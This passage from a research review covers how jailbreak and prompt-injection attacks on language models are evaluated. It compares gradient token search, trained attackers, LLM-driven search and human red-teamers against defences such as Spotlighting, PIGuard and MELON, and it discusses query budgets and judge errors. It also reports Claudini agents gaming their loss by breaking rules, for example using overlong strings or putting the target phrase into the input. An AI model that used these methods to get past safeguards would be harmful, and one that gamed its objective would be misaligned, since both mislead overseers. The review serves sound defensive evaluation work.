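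Ahmed and colleagues' explanation for the Gradient Cuff result is also incomplete. They say the target shows little sign of refusing because it plays along with the puzzle, but that should also apply to WordGame without GCG, which Gradient Cuff blocked completely.

None of these chains used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Zhang et al. and Ahmed et al. prompted existing models instead. A trained attacker would presumably write better prompts, leaving less for the token search to improve. The optimised string also puts gibberish into an otherwise fluent prompt, which a perplexity filter can detect.

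### Translating the string into prose

Reversing the order of the chain avoids that drawback. In *Deciphering the Chaos*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) first used a variant of GCG to find a string that worked on an open model, then had a language model interpret the string and rewrite the whole prompt as ordinary prose. This works because the strings carry some meaning. One of them contained fragments that seemed to specify a tone and format, and the target model's replies followed both.

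Translating the prompts with Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate on OpenAI's models by 45.5 points. Average perplexity fell from about 2,000 to about 14, so a perplexity filter would catch few of the translated prompts. Across seven commercial models, including several versions of GPT and Claude 3, the attack succeeded on an average of 81.8% of HarmBench requests within ten tries.

This division of labour suits closed models. The search needs gradients, so it runs on an open model, and the translation carries over the idea behind the string instead of its exact tokens. It is hard to show that the idea came from the search, because a capable model asked to disguise a request ten times will sometimes succeed without any help, as PAIR does. Evaluators using this chain should therefore compare it with ten rewrites by the same model without the optimised string.

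### Why run several attacks separately

One reason to use a portfolio of attacks is that a real attacker needs only one method that works. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, describes robustness as a worst-case property and points out that a test can be highly adaptive within one technique and still overstate robustness because it leaves out another. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding in their own attacks that the best template differed from model to model and no single method worked on all of them.

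There are two ways to score a portfolio. The simpler one reports the highest success rate of any attack. The other counts a test case as broken if at least one attack breaks it. If $s_{ik}$ is 1 when attack $k$ succeeds on case $i$ and 0 otherwise, this union is

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k s_{ik}, \qquad \max_k \mathrm{ASR}_k \le U \le \min\Big(1, \sum_k \mathrm{ASR}_k\Big).$$

Suppose one attack succeeds on 60% of cases and another on 30%. Together they break 60% of cases if the second succeeds only where the first does, and 90% if their successes don't overlap. A weak attack can therefore be worth running if it succeeds on cases the stronger one misses. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes search-based prompt injection as generally less effective than the reinforcement-learning kind, but an evaluator deciding whether to leave it out would also need to know how much their successes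 overlap.

### Twelve defences and four families of attack

The largest published set of adaptive attacks on language-model defences comes from Nasr and colleagues. They used four families of attack:

- **Gradient-based:** the original GCG.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the attacker trained with GRPO.
- **Search:** a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrites earlier attempts, and a second model grades the results from 1 to 10. This search works on whole passages of text and doesn't use gradients.
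- **People:** more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The trained attacker had considerable advantages. It started from a closed-source model with no safety training, so it had not learned to refuse to write attacks. It read the methodology section of each defence's original paper, and it made 160 attempts at a test case for each update, in 32 sessions of five rounds.

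In one test, the search attack succeeded more often when it was given a description of the defence. The defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool calls. The attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the researchers did not disclose the defence, and 95% of the time when they supplied a full description.

For each defence, they ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work. The table shows the automated attacks and their results. Where there are two figures, the first is for a defence protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro and the second is for the same defence protecting GPT-5 Mini. Without any defence, the search succeeded 100% of the time on Gemini and 75% on GPT-5 Mini.

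| Type of defence | Defence | Automated attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search | 99%, 47% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95%, 69% |
| | RPO | Trained attacker | 98% |
| | | GCG | 96% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Trained attacker | 100% |
| | StruQ | Trained attacker | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign-70B | Search | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI | Search | 90%, 81% |
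| | PromptGuard | Search | 94%, 75% |
| | Model Armor | Search | 90%, 56% |
| | PIGuard | Search | 71%, 49% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Trained attacker | Over 80% |
| | MELON | Search | 89%, 71% |

The prompting defences add text that reminds the model what it should do. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, uses gradient-based optimisation to find a protective prompt.

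The training defences had all learned from examples of attacks, and new attacks got past them almost every time.

The filters did a little better, especially PIGuard. But PIGuard also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Switching it on lowered Gemini's success rate on ordinary user tasks from 74% to 39%.

Data Sentinel's figure measures something slightly different from the others. The attacker had to make the model do a different classification task from the one the user wanted, and the model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as a model with no defence.

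The claim that the attacks broke nearly everything fits the Gemini results better than the GPT-5 Mini results. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini it cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 of the 80 test cases. Nasr and colleagues expect, but didn't show, that a larger budget would raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini. This is plausible because they ran the search only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs.

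The paper also left out defences that plan all of an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted data, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. It therefore doesn't show that every known kind of defence is weak. It does note that these defences work only for a limited range of tasks.

### What the paper shows about combining attacks

The study used four attack families against twelve defences, but it didn't test whether several kinds of attack are better than one. The search and the human participants attacked eight of the defences, and the trained attacker attacked the other four. GCG attacked only RPO. No defence faced both the trained attacker and the search, so the results can't be used to rank those two methods.

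RPO is the only defence on which a trained attacker and gradient-based token search can be compared, and they did about equally well, with success rates of 98% and 96%. Running both could have raised the combined success rate by at most two points. The paper also didn't test a chain or hybrid pipeline that passed one method's output to the other. It is strong evidence for adaptive testing, but it doesn't measure any benefit from combining reinforcement learning with gradients.

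The trained attacker's reward for RPO and circuit breakers did borrow from token search, though. It combined the score from HarmBench's classifier with what is essentially GCG's objective. Adding that objective might have helped the attacker learn from failed attempts, but there was no run without it to compare against.

Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on text "still unreliable" and recommend methods that work directly with text. They argue that the space of possible prompts is huge and discrete, and that a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. They may be right, but their own experiments provide little support, since the one gradient attack they ran succeeded 96% of the time. The instability that Hofer and colleagues saw in GCG on AgentDojo is better evidence.

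### People against automated search

In 29 scenarios, the search and the human participants attacked the same combination of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%), using up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison didn't include the trained attacker or GCG, so it doesn't show how they would have performed relative to people.

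The human figure is itself a portfolio result, because it combines the successes of everyone who tried a scenario, which could be several hundred people. It is compared with a single run of the search. Most individual submissions failed, and in one challenge against GPT-5 Mini only 0.2% worked.

The search came much closer to matching individual participants. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search was about as good as a dedicated competitor, but a crowd was better than either. Several independent runs of the search would probably have closed some of the gap, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. They might not have closed all of it, because repeated runs of one program are likely to be more alike than attempts by different people.

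### Agents that design the search

A language model can also improve token search without writing any part of the attack. In *Claudini*, an AI agent writes the search algorithm, which then finds the tokens. The agent starts with code for 33 published methods and a record of how well each performed. In each round it reads the results so far, writes a new optimiser, runs it on a GPU and checks the loss. It repeats this about 100 times, and people intervene only if it cheats or gets stuck.

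This is a sensible way to divide the work. Choosing among thousands of possible token swaps requires many quick numerical evaluations, which a program can do far faster than a language model. Noticing that one method's momentum might work well with another's way of choosing candidates requires understanding the code. In a chain, by contrast, both methods write part of the same prompt and can interfere with each other, as GCG and WordGame did.

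The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. With the full library, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss on one test to 0.12, compared with 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. For GPT-5.5, the losses were 1.06 and 6.03. Most of the new versions differed from earlier ones only in their settings, and the few original ideas were mainly ways to free the search when it got stuck.

The agents also cheated. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began to use strings longer than the rules allowed, try many random seeds and start from the best string of the previous run. The training loss fell sharply, but results on held-out cases did not improve. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that the input had room for the whole target phrase and put the phrase there at the start. This gave a very low loss, but on Meta-SecAlign the method did worse than a tuned version of a published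 one. Evaluators who use such agents therefore need test cases that the agents never see.

People still have to choose the objective. The agents were trying to force a model to produce exact tokens, and REINFORCE-GCG ranked near the bottom of the 33 methods on that task. The researchers had replaced its harmfulness judge with a count of matching tokens, which removed its main advantage. An agent that only sees these scores has little reason to build on REINFORCE-GCG, even though rewarding harmful replies often makes a jailbreak more successful.

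Similar agents can work on other parts of an evaluation. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences for image classifiers. According to *Claudini*, the best agents broke 21% of the real defences and 75% of the versions written as hacking exercises. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) uses a research loop to find weaknesses in production agents and saves explanations of the failures for later tests to confirm or refute.

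*Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated research. That would be a much higher standard than withstanding GCG on its default settings, but the research doesn't always produce an adaptive attack. The algorithms that beat Meta-SecAlign-70B every time came from experiments on three unrelated models, and the agents never saw the defence. In the GPT-OSS-Safeguard experiment, however, the agents developed their methods against the target itself. An evaluator who wants to call a test adaptive should have the agents develop their attacks against the defence being tested.

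## Giving each attack a comparable budget

Training an attacker takes the same compute whether the evaluator attacks ten test cases or ten thousand, and each case then takes only a few tries. A token search that optimises a separate string for each case needs almost no compute up front, but it repeats the full search for every case. Which attack uses less compute overall therefore depends on the number of cases.

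### When training pays for itself

In an invented example, training an attacker uses 50,000 target calls, and the trained attacker then makes 10 calls per test case. The search needs no training but makes 2,000 calls per case.

| Test cases | Total calls, trained attacker | Total calls, search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,100 | 20,000 |
| 25 | 50,250 | 50,000 |
| 26 | 50,260 | 52,000 |
| 100 | 51,000 | 200,000 |

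Training pays off from the 26th case. If training costs $T$, the trained attacker costs $a$ per case and the search costs $s$ per case, the two totals are equal at

$$n = \frac{T}{s-a},$$

which here is 50,000/1,990, or about 25.1 cases.

This assumes that the two attacks work equally well and that one training run covers every case. Suppose instead that the evaluator tests five versions of a defence on 20 cases each, and retrains the attacker for each version. The trained attacker now needs 251,000 calls for the same 100 cases, while the search still needs 200,000. Reusing the old attacker would save most of those 251,000 calls, but that attacker would no longer be adapted to the defence being tested.

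Hybrid pipelines can also require computation up front. AmpleGCG was trained on GCG searches for 445 requests, so it must handle about 445 new requests before it saves computation over running GCG separately for each one.

Up-front queries also make budgets easy to misdescribe. Chen and colleagues tested how well AutoInject's strings carry over to new tasks and models, with RL-Hammer as the comparison. They describe AutoInject's budget as much smaller, at 260 queries per string against RL-Hammer's 3,900. But the 3,900 queries trained one attacker on 114 tasks, or about 34 queries per task, and that attacker can write injections for any number of new cases. AutoInject's five strings each had their own training run, so together they could have used up to 1,300 queries. Chen and colleagues also chose the five source tasks for their high success rates. They presumably had to run AutoInject on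 other tasks to identify these five, and the total doesn't include those runs.

AutoInject did significantly better on four of five target models when the strings had to work across all of AgentDojo's settings. However, 3,900 queries is about 4% of the 99,200 attempts in the RL-Hammer run described in *Heads of Security*, so the result is weak evidence about a fully trained RL-Hammer.

### What to count

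Papers also differ in what they count as a "query". *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts one call for every reply the target generates, while *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing the robustness of open-weight models, counts forward passes. The difference is large for GCG because the search only needs the probability of a fixed phrase. A standard run of 256,000 candidates can therefore finish without generating any replies, and one more call is enough to check the final string.

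Chen and colleagues write that the optimisation attacks in their comparison had "equivalent query budgets". Their figures for GCG come from Hofer and colleagues, whose runs evaluated 204,800 candidates each. AutoInject had 260 queries, each of which ran an agent through a task. Some way of converting between candidates and queries might make those budgets equal, but Chen and colleagues don't give one. AutoInject's lead over GCG on Qwen3-4B, 42.5% to 23.0%, therefore can't be taken as a result at equal budgets.

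Floating-point operations, or FLOPs, measure all of an attack's computation on one scale, and using them can change which attack looks more efficient. Suppose that in each of RL-Hammer's 99,200 training attempts, an attacker with 8 billion parameters writes 200 tokens and a target of the same size processes 1,000. The token counts are guesses. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token and a backward pass about four, so the whole training run takes about $2.9 \times 10^{18}$ operations. That equals about 28 standard GCG runs, based on the operation count that Zhao and colleagues measured on Llama 2. RL-Hammer would therefore use fewer total operations than GCG after around 30 cases, but it would always use more generated replies, because GCG needs almost none.

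Wall time is the easiest unit to measure but the hardest to compare, because attacks run on different hardware and some spend much of their time waiting. Chen and colleagues report that AutoInject takes about 1.5 hours to use its 260 queries on a Titan RTX, an older graphics card, and spends most of that time waiting for the target's API. A GCG run by Hofer and colleagues also takes about 1.5 hours, but on an H200, a far faster card that is busy throughout. Their TAP run took 0.6 hours, but GPT-5 wrote the attacks on OpenAI's hardware.

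| Unit | Where it works well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Closed models, where calls cost money and may get an account banned | Forward passes without a reply, and all work by the attacker model |
| FLOPs | Open models of known size | The risk of detection, and the cost of closed models, whose size is secret |
| Wall time | Planning an evaluation on particular hardware | Differences in hardware, parallel running and API delays |

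None of these units properly accounts for how capable the attacker model is. A call to GPT-5 and a call to a model with 1.5 billion parameters both count as one attacker call, and GPT-5's FLOPs are unknown. The choice of attacker model can change a ranking. Chen and colleagues list TAP at 36.6% on Qwen3-4B, below AutoInject's 42.5%. Hofer and colleagues report that 36.6% for TAP with GPT-5-mini writing the attacks, and 44.6% with GPT-5, which is slightly above AutoInject.

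### Counting operations

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure attacks in FLOPs. They plot the share of requests broken against the average computation spent per request, and then read off how much computation it takes to break half of them. They charge each step of GCG at

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128+\beta)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J.$$

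The first term covers testing 128 candidates and computing the gradient. $N_M$ is the number of parameters in the target, $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request plus the editable tokens, and $\beta$, set to 3, is the compute for the gradient, measured in forward passes. The second term covers generating a reply of $L_{\text{gen}}$ tokens. The last covers reading $L_J$ tokens with a judge that has $N_J$ parameters.

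For a target and a judge with 8 billion parameters each, and lengths in the middle of the ranges that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, one step costs:

| Part of the step | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Candidates and gradient | 210 |
| Reply | 4 |
| Judge | 32 |
| Total | 246 |

They compare GCG with PAIR and with JailBroken, which wraps the request in a randomly chosen template from a set of eight. A JailBroken step needs only the reply and the judge, so it costs about 36 trillion operations. These are the success rates on HarmBench within ten steps:

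| Target | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B, fully trained | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |

GCG used the most computation and had the lowest success rate, apart from a tie on the smallest model. On the base version of Tulu 3, where all three attacks reached 100%, Ehghaghi and colleagues report that GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as JailBroken to succeed on half of the requests.

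Their absolute figures don't match their own formula. They report that GCG needs 59.3 trillion operations to reach 50% on that base model, but a single step on a model of that size should take at least 199 trillion, even with the shortest lengths they mention. They also report 9.2 trillion for JailBroken, but one reply and one verdict should take at least about 32 trillion. The totals are best ignored until someone explains the difference. Their second summary measure, average efficiency, is defined as an average success rate between 0 and 1 but reported in risk per trillion operations, so it also needs checking.

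The ratio of 6.4 fits the formula, under which a GCG step takes between 6 and 7 times as much compute as a JailBroken step. That fit makes the ratio less interesting, because both attacks probably succeed almost at once on a model that hardly resists, so the ratio reflects little more than the difference in compute per step.

Comparisons between models of different sizes are less reliable. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 7B version increased GCG's compute 20 times and JailBroken's only 2.8 times. They conclude that size protects well against gradient attacks but poorly against templates. But by their formula, the judge accounts for almost 90% of the compute in a JailBroken step even on an 8B target, and the judge stays the same size when the target grows. JailBroken's compute per step would therefore barely rise with a larger target, however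 robust that target was. The success rates are better evidence for their conclusion, since GCG's fell by 26 points between those two models and JailBroken's by only 5.

The biggest limitation is that GCG ran for at most ten steps, compared with 500 in the standard setting. It also used 128 candidates per step instead of 512, so it made at most 1,280 evaluations instead of 256,000. Each step changes one token, so at least half of the 20 starting tokens remain at the end. GCG's 36% on Qwen3-4B is the result of a very short run, and these curves don't show whether it would overtake the other attacks in a full one.

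The curves are more useful for showing that a ranking of models can depend on the budget. Against PAIR, Qwen3-4B was more robust than Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training, when the attacker had little computation, but less robust when the attacker had more. Both models are the same size, so the errors in the totals shouldn't affect this comparison much.

### Counting target calls

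He and colleagues argue for measuring budgets in target calls instead of FLOPs. Every black-box attack has to call the target, and anyone can count the calls, even on a closed model. Providers also limit and monitor calls. The protocol in *Fair ASR* gives every attack the same number of calls per request and reports the success rate at each budget up to that limit. Refusals, blocked replies and replies generated during an attack's warm-up all count toward the limit.

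They tested eleven attacks, including TAP and best-of-N sampling, which sends randomly altered copies of the request until one works. These are their results against Llama-3.1-8B on 200 HarmBench requests:

| Target calls per request | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

Whether TAP or best-of-N sampling breaks more requests depends on the call limit and the target. TAP broke 34 more requests than best-of-N with a limit of five calls, but nine fewer with a limit of 100. Under the larger limit, TAP still reached its successes sooner and used an average of 16.2 calls per request, compared with 27.4 for best-of-N. After 100 calls, TAP led on GPT-4o by 85.0% to 54.5%, but best-of-N led by 71.0% to 22.5% on the more resistant of two open OpenAI models.

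TAP used a 7-billion-parameter model to write its attacks here, and might well have done better with a stronger one. He and colleagues used the same model for every attack that needs an attacker model, which makes the comparison between those attacks fairer than most.

Counting only target calls can understate how much work an attack does, because it leaves out the steps before each call. ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and places them inside other tasks, had the highest average success rate of the eleven attacks and used only 3.9 target calls per request. But it checks whether each rewrite is still harmful, and may rewrite a request up to ten times before calling the target. He and colleagues therefore count attacker calls separately. Among the attacks driven by a language model, none used both the fewest target calls and the fewest attacker calls at every success level they examined. When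 they removed a similar check from an attack of their own, average attacker calls fell from 19.0 to 7.0 and the success rate rose slightly.

As He and colleagues acknowledge, counting target calls ignores the number of tokens and the price, and the protocol has no way to count human work. For example, one hand-written template from a set called CodeAttack succeeded on 62% of requests with a single call, but the time somebody spent writing it doesn't count toward its budget.

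The eleven attacks include neither a gradient search nor a trained attacker, and it isn't clear how the protocol would handle them. GCG would use almost none of its allowance, while a trained attacker would exceed its allowance before the test began. A limit of 100 calls on each of 200 requests allows 20,000 calls, and RL-Hammer's training took 99,200 attempts, about five times as many. Dividing the training calls among the test cases would at least give a number of calls per case. In the invented example, the trained attacker would use 510 calls for each of 100 cases.

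### AutoDojo's test at matched budgets

*AutoDojo*, by Ma and colleagues, comes closer to the comparison that evaluators need by giving two trained attackers and a search the same number of rollouts (complete runs of the target agent). However, the search works on whole passages of text and uses no gradients, so the test still leaves out token search.

The search optimises one injection for each combination of an attacker's goal and a place to plant it:

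1. It begins with a list of injections from existing attacks, ranked by how often they worked.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, studies the top five and guesses why each worked or failed and what kind of defence is present.
3. The same model writes one new injection.
4. The benchmark plants the injection where several different user tasks will encounter it, and counts how many times the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
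5. The new injection joins the list, and after six rounds the search returns the best one it has written.

Ma and colleagues compared this with RL-Hammer, PISmith and two attacks that don't train a model, TopicAttack and AgentVigil. TopicAttack leads up to the injected instruction with an invented conversation, and AgentVigil runs a tree search over templates. Ma and colleagues tested the attacks against GPT-4o-mini on 389 cases from three of AgentDojo's four settings. The last column shows results for AgentDojo's fixed template, which they report separately.

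| Defence | AutoDojo | Best of the four other attacks | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| DataFilter | 33.4% | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| PIGuard | 28.0% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 5.1% | 8.2% |

AutoDojo beat the other four attacks against every defence except DRIFT and ROPE, and it tied with PISmith against ROPE. DRIFT checks the agent's actions against a plan, and ROPE blocks sensitive actions whose details come from untrusted text.

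The fixed template's results, in the last column, make this less impressive. The template needs no optimisation, yet it did better than the best of the four other attacks with no defence and against DataFilter and Progent. It also beat AutoDojo in two of the four rows, because Ma and colleagues don't let AutoDojo return an injection it started with. That rule makes sense for measuring what the search adds, but a real attacker would just use the template. The trained attackers did worse than the template, which suggests that the matched budget was too small for them to learn much.

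The budget was small. If each of the six rounds tests every case once, the total is 2,334 rollouts. PISmith's published schedule makes ten passes through 280 pairs of tasks, with 16 attempts at each pair per pass, for a total of 44,800 rollouts. Limiting PISmith to the search's budget therefore gave it roughly a twentieth of its usual training.

Ma and colleagues also ran both trained attackers on their published schedules. Both improved against nearly every defence, and PISmith improved substantially, but AutoDojo was still the strongest attack against eight defences. This initially looks like strong evidence for the search, since AutoDojo used far fewer rollouts.

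The main confound is the model that writes the attacks. AutoDojo used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models available to Ma and colleagues, while RL-Hammer trained an 8-billion-parameter model and PISmith a 4-billion-parameter one. Replacing Gemini with either of two DeepSeek models lowered AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 26.2% or 24.9%, but those models are also large and capable. Nobody ran AutoDojo with an attack-writing model as small as the trained attackers. For TAP, the choice between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini alone made a 34.5-point difference in one of the tests by Hofer and colleagues.

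Other differences also favoured the search:

- **Practice on the test.** AutoDojo optimised each injection for the goal and location it would face in the test. PISmith's published schedule trains it in AgentDojo's office setting, which isn't in the test. Ma and colleagues left that setting out because agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases, which would also make it a poor place for PISmith to learn.
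- **Borrowed training.** AutoDojo's starting list included injections from RL-Hammer. The matched budget covers AutoDojo's six rounds, but apparently not the training behind those injections.
- **Single runs.** Ma and colleagues ran each configuration once and advise against reading anything into small differences. The gaps on Progent and ROPE are too small to mean much.

Extra rounds made little difference to AutoDojo. Its success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Most of its success therefore came from the injections it started with and Gemini's attempts in the first two rounds, which again suggests that the quality of the model writing the injections matters.

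Chen and colleagues got the opposite result when they gave both attacks the same writer. They compared AutoInject with their own version of the search that Nasr and colleagues used. Both attacks had a 1.5-billion-parameter writer, GPT-4o-mini as the grader and 260 queries. Their success rates were similar on small targets, with 42.5% for AutoInject and 40.0% for the search on Qwen3-4B, and 35.0% for each on Gemma3-4B. On GPT-5-nano, a harder target, AutoInject succeeded on 36.6% of banking cases and the search on 13.9%.

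That comparison may instead be unfair to the search. The original search had a far stronger writer and about three times as many queries, and a weak writer probably harms a search that relies on a language model's judgement more than it harms an attacker that can learn. The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 avoids this problem and favours training, though the training required an enormous amount of computation.

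AutoDojo is good evidence that an evaluator with a few thousand rollouts and access to a frontier model should probably prompt that model before training a small one. It only weakly supports the claim that search is better than reinforcement learning. Testing that claim would require running four attacks on the same cases, one for each combination of writer size (small or large) and method (prompting or training).

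### What to log

*AdversariaLLM* automatically records three measures of effort for each attack: forward passes, wall time and FLOPs. It splits each measure between finding the attack and sampling replies to it. This matters because almost all of the effort in best-of-N sampling goes to sampling replies, while in GCG almost all of it goes to finding the string. An evaluator who has plenty of compute but can query the target only occasionally will care mainly about the sampling effort.

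The toolbox also tests the attack after every step by default, so one run gives the success rate at every smaller budget. It saves all the settings and the exact tokens the model received. Those details can matter as much as the budget. In one comparison on Llama 2, fixing errors in how other tools handled tokens raised GCG's success rate by up to 28%, with the same model, data and algorithm.

Its resource tracking, as the paper describes it, has no entry for training an attacker. AmpleGCG, one of the toolbox's twelve attacks, would therefore look almost free. A comparison with trained attackers needs a third category:

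| Stage | Trained attacker | Token search |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Every training attempt, including failed runs and tuning | Tuning, and any search on substitute models |
| Finding an attack for each case | Drafts, and the target's responses to them | Gradient steps and candidates tested |
| Sampling replies for each case | Replies to the submitted attack | Replies to the finished string |

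For each stage, the log should include the number of replies the target generated, the number of forward passes and the token counts. It should also list the attacker and judge models, with the number of calls to each. FLOPs are worth adding when the model sizes are public, and wall time when the hardware is listed next to it. If an attack starts from another attack's output, the log should include the resources used to produce that output, or a note that they are unknown.

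The report should also state how many test cases the up-front compute was spread over and include at least one baseline that needs no training or search, such as a fixed template. Readers can then put their own number of test cases into the break-even formula. A developer running thousands of tests on one model may reasonably choose a different attack from an outside evaluator running 50.

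## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Even when two attacks have equal budgets, their success rates may not be comparable, because papers use "attack success rate" for several different quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat each rate as an estimate of an unknown quantity, such as the chance that a harmful request gets a harmful answer within 50 tries. They argue that two rates are comparable if the unknown quantities are worth comparing and each rate is a reasonably accurate estimate. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that recruiting more patients wouldn't fix.

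### One try against 392

The same mismatch occurred in a published comparison on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings. It drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. GCG got only one reply, to its final string. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces in a run.

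If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

An attack that works 5% of the time has a probability of $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A paper could correctly report either number as the attack success rate.

The formula also assumes that every case is equally hard. If half the cases have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance, the average is still 5%, but only about half of the cases fall within 50 attempts. Real cases also vary in difficulty. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that repeating attacks on an AgentDojo agent 25 times for each of five attacker goals raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every goal had a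 57% chance per attempt, the rate would have reached nearly 100%, so evaluators who want the rate for 50 attempts have to measure it directly instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

Repeating a request unchanged can eventually produce a harmful reply, so a jailbreak that needs 50 tries should have to beat 50 plain repeats. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times, unchanged, at a high sampling temperature. At least one reply was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries, though under a slightly different judge.

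The requests probably explain part of that 83%. Some asked for things most people wouldn't call harmful, such as tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where an answer would clearly break the OpenAI policy the test set cited. Seven were borderline and two were fine. When a model answers such requests, the success rate rises even though its safeguards haven't failed.

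Papers also differ in how they combine attempts. Some use "Top-1" to mean the success rate of the best single template, while others use it to mean the share of requests for which at least one template succeeds, which can be much higher.

The number and arrangement of attempts can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack, DeepInception, wraps the request in layers of science fiction, and another has the target model rephrase the request repeatedly. On Vicuna-7B, DeepInception scored 32% with one reply per request, and rephrasing scored 64% with up to 25. When both could use up to five replies, DeepInception scored 66% and rephrasing 16%. The change also cut rephrasing from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may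 not explain the whole reversal. They ran each version only once, but noise is unlikely to explain a swing of 82 points.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Even with the same attempts and requests, two rates can differ because the judge makes different mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per case, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

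$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each model, which overall accuracy doesn't show. For these figures to hold, the judge must have a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second.

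The same thing can happen with two attacks on one model. Suppose attack A truly succeeds 50% of the time and attack B only 40%, and the judge has the first pair of error rates on A's replies and the second pair on B's. A measures 46% and B measures $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 54\%$, so the weaker attack wins. If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the truth:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

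For B, that is $(0.54 - 0.30)/0.60 = 0.40$. The correction needs human labels for replies to each attack, which papers rarely collect.

False positives add up over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. Here is what happens when each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the judge is perfect, and when no attempt ever succeeds but the judge has a 2% false-positive rate:

| Attempts per case | Real success rate of 5%, perfect judge | No real successes, 2% false positives |
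|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 64% |
| 100 | 99% | 87% |

If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attempts as successes, then with 50 attempts per case it would report that a completely useless attack breaks 64% of cases. This again assumes independent errors. If the judge's mistakes are concentrated on a few requests, the total will be lower, but finding out how much lower requires checking the judge's decisions.

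Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, without any jailbreak. The measured success rate across requests was 100% with a keyword check that looks only for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with Qwen3-30B, a language model following the StrongREJECT scoring instructions. With a single reply per request, all three rates were 0%. One author's informal reading of the replies put the figure at about 42%, which suggests that repetition does get some harmful answers out of the model, but that more than half of the keyword check's successes were false.

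### Why optimised attacks need a second judge

An optimised attack keeps the candidate with the highest score, so it tends to select replies that the judge has scored wrongly. Suppose a search tries 512 candidates, none of which works, and the judge wrongly gives a high score to 1% of replies. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate gets a high score is $1 - 0.99^{512}$, or 99.4%. The judge's error rate on the finished attacks from such searches is therefore close to 100%, although it is 1% on ordinary replies.

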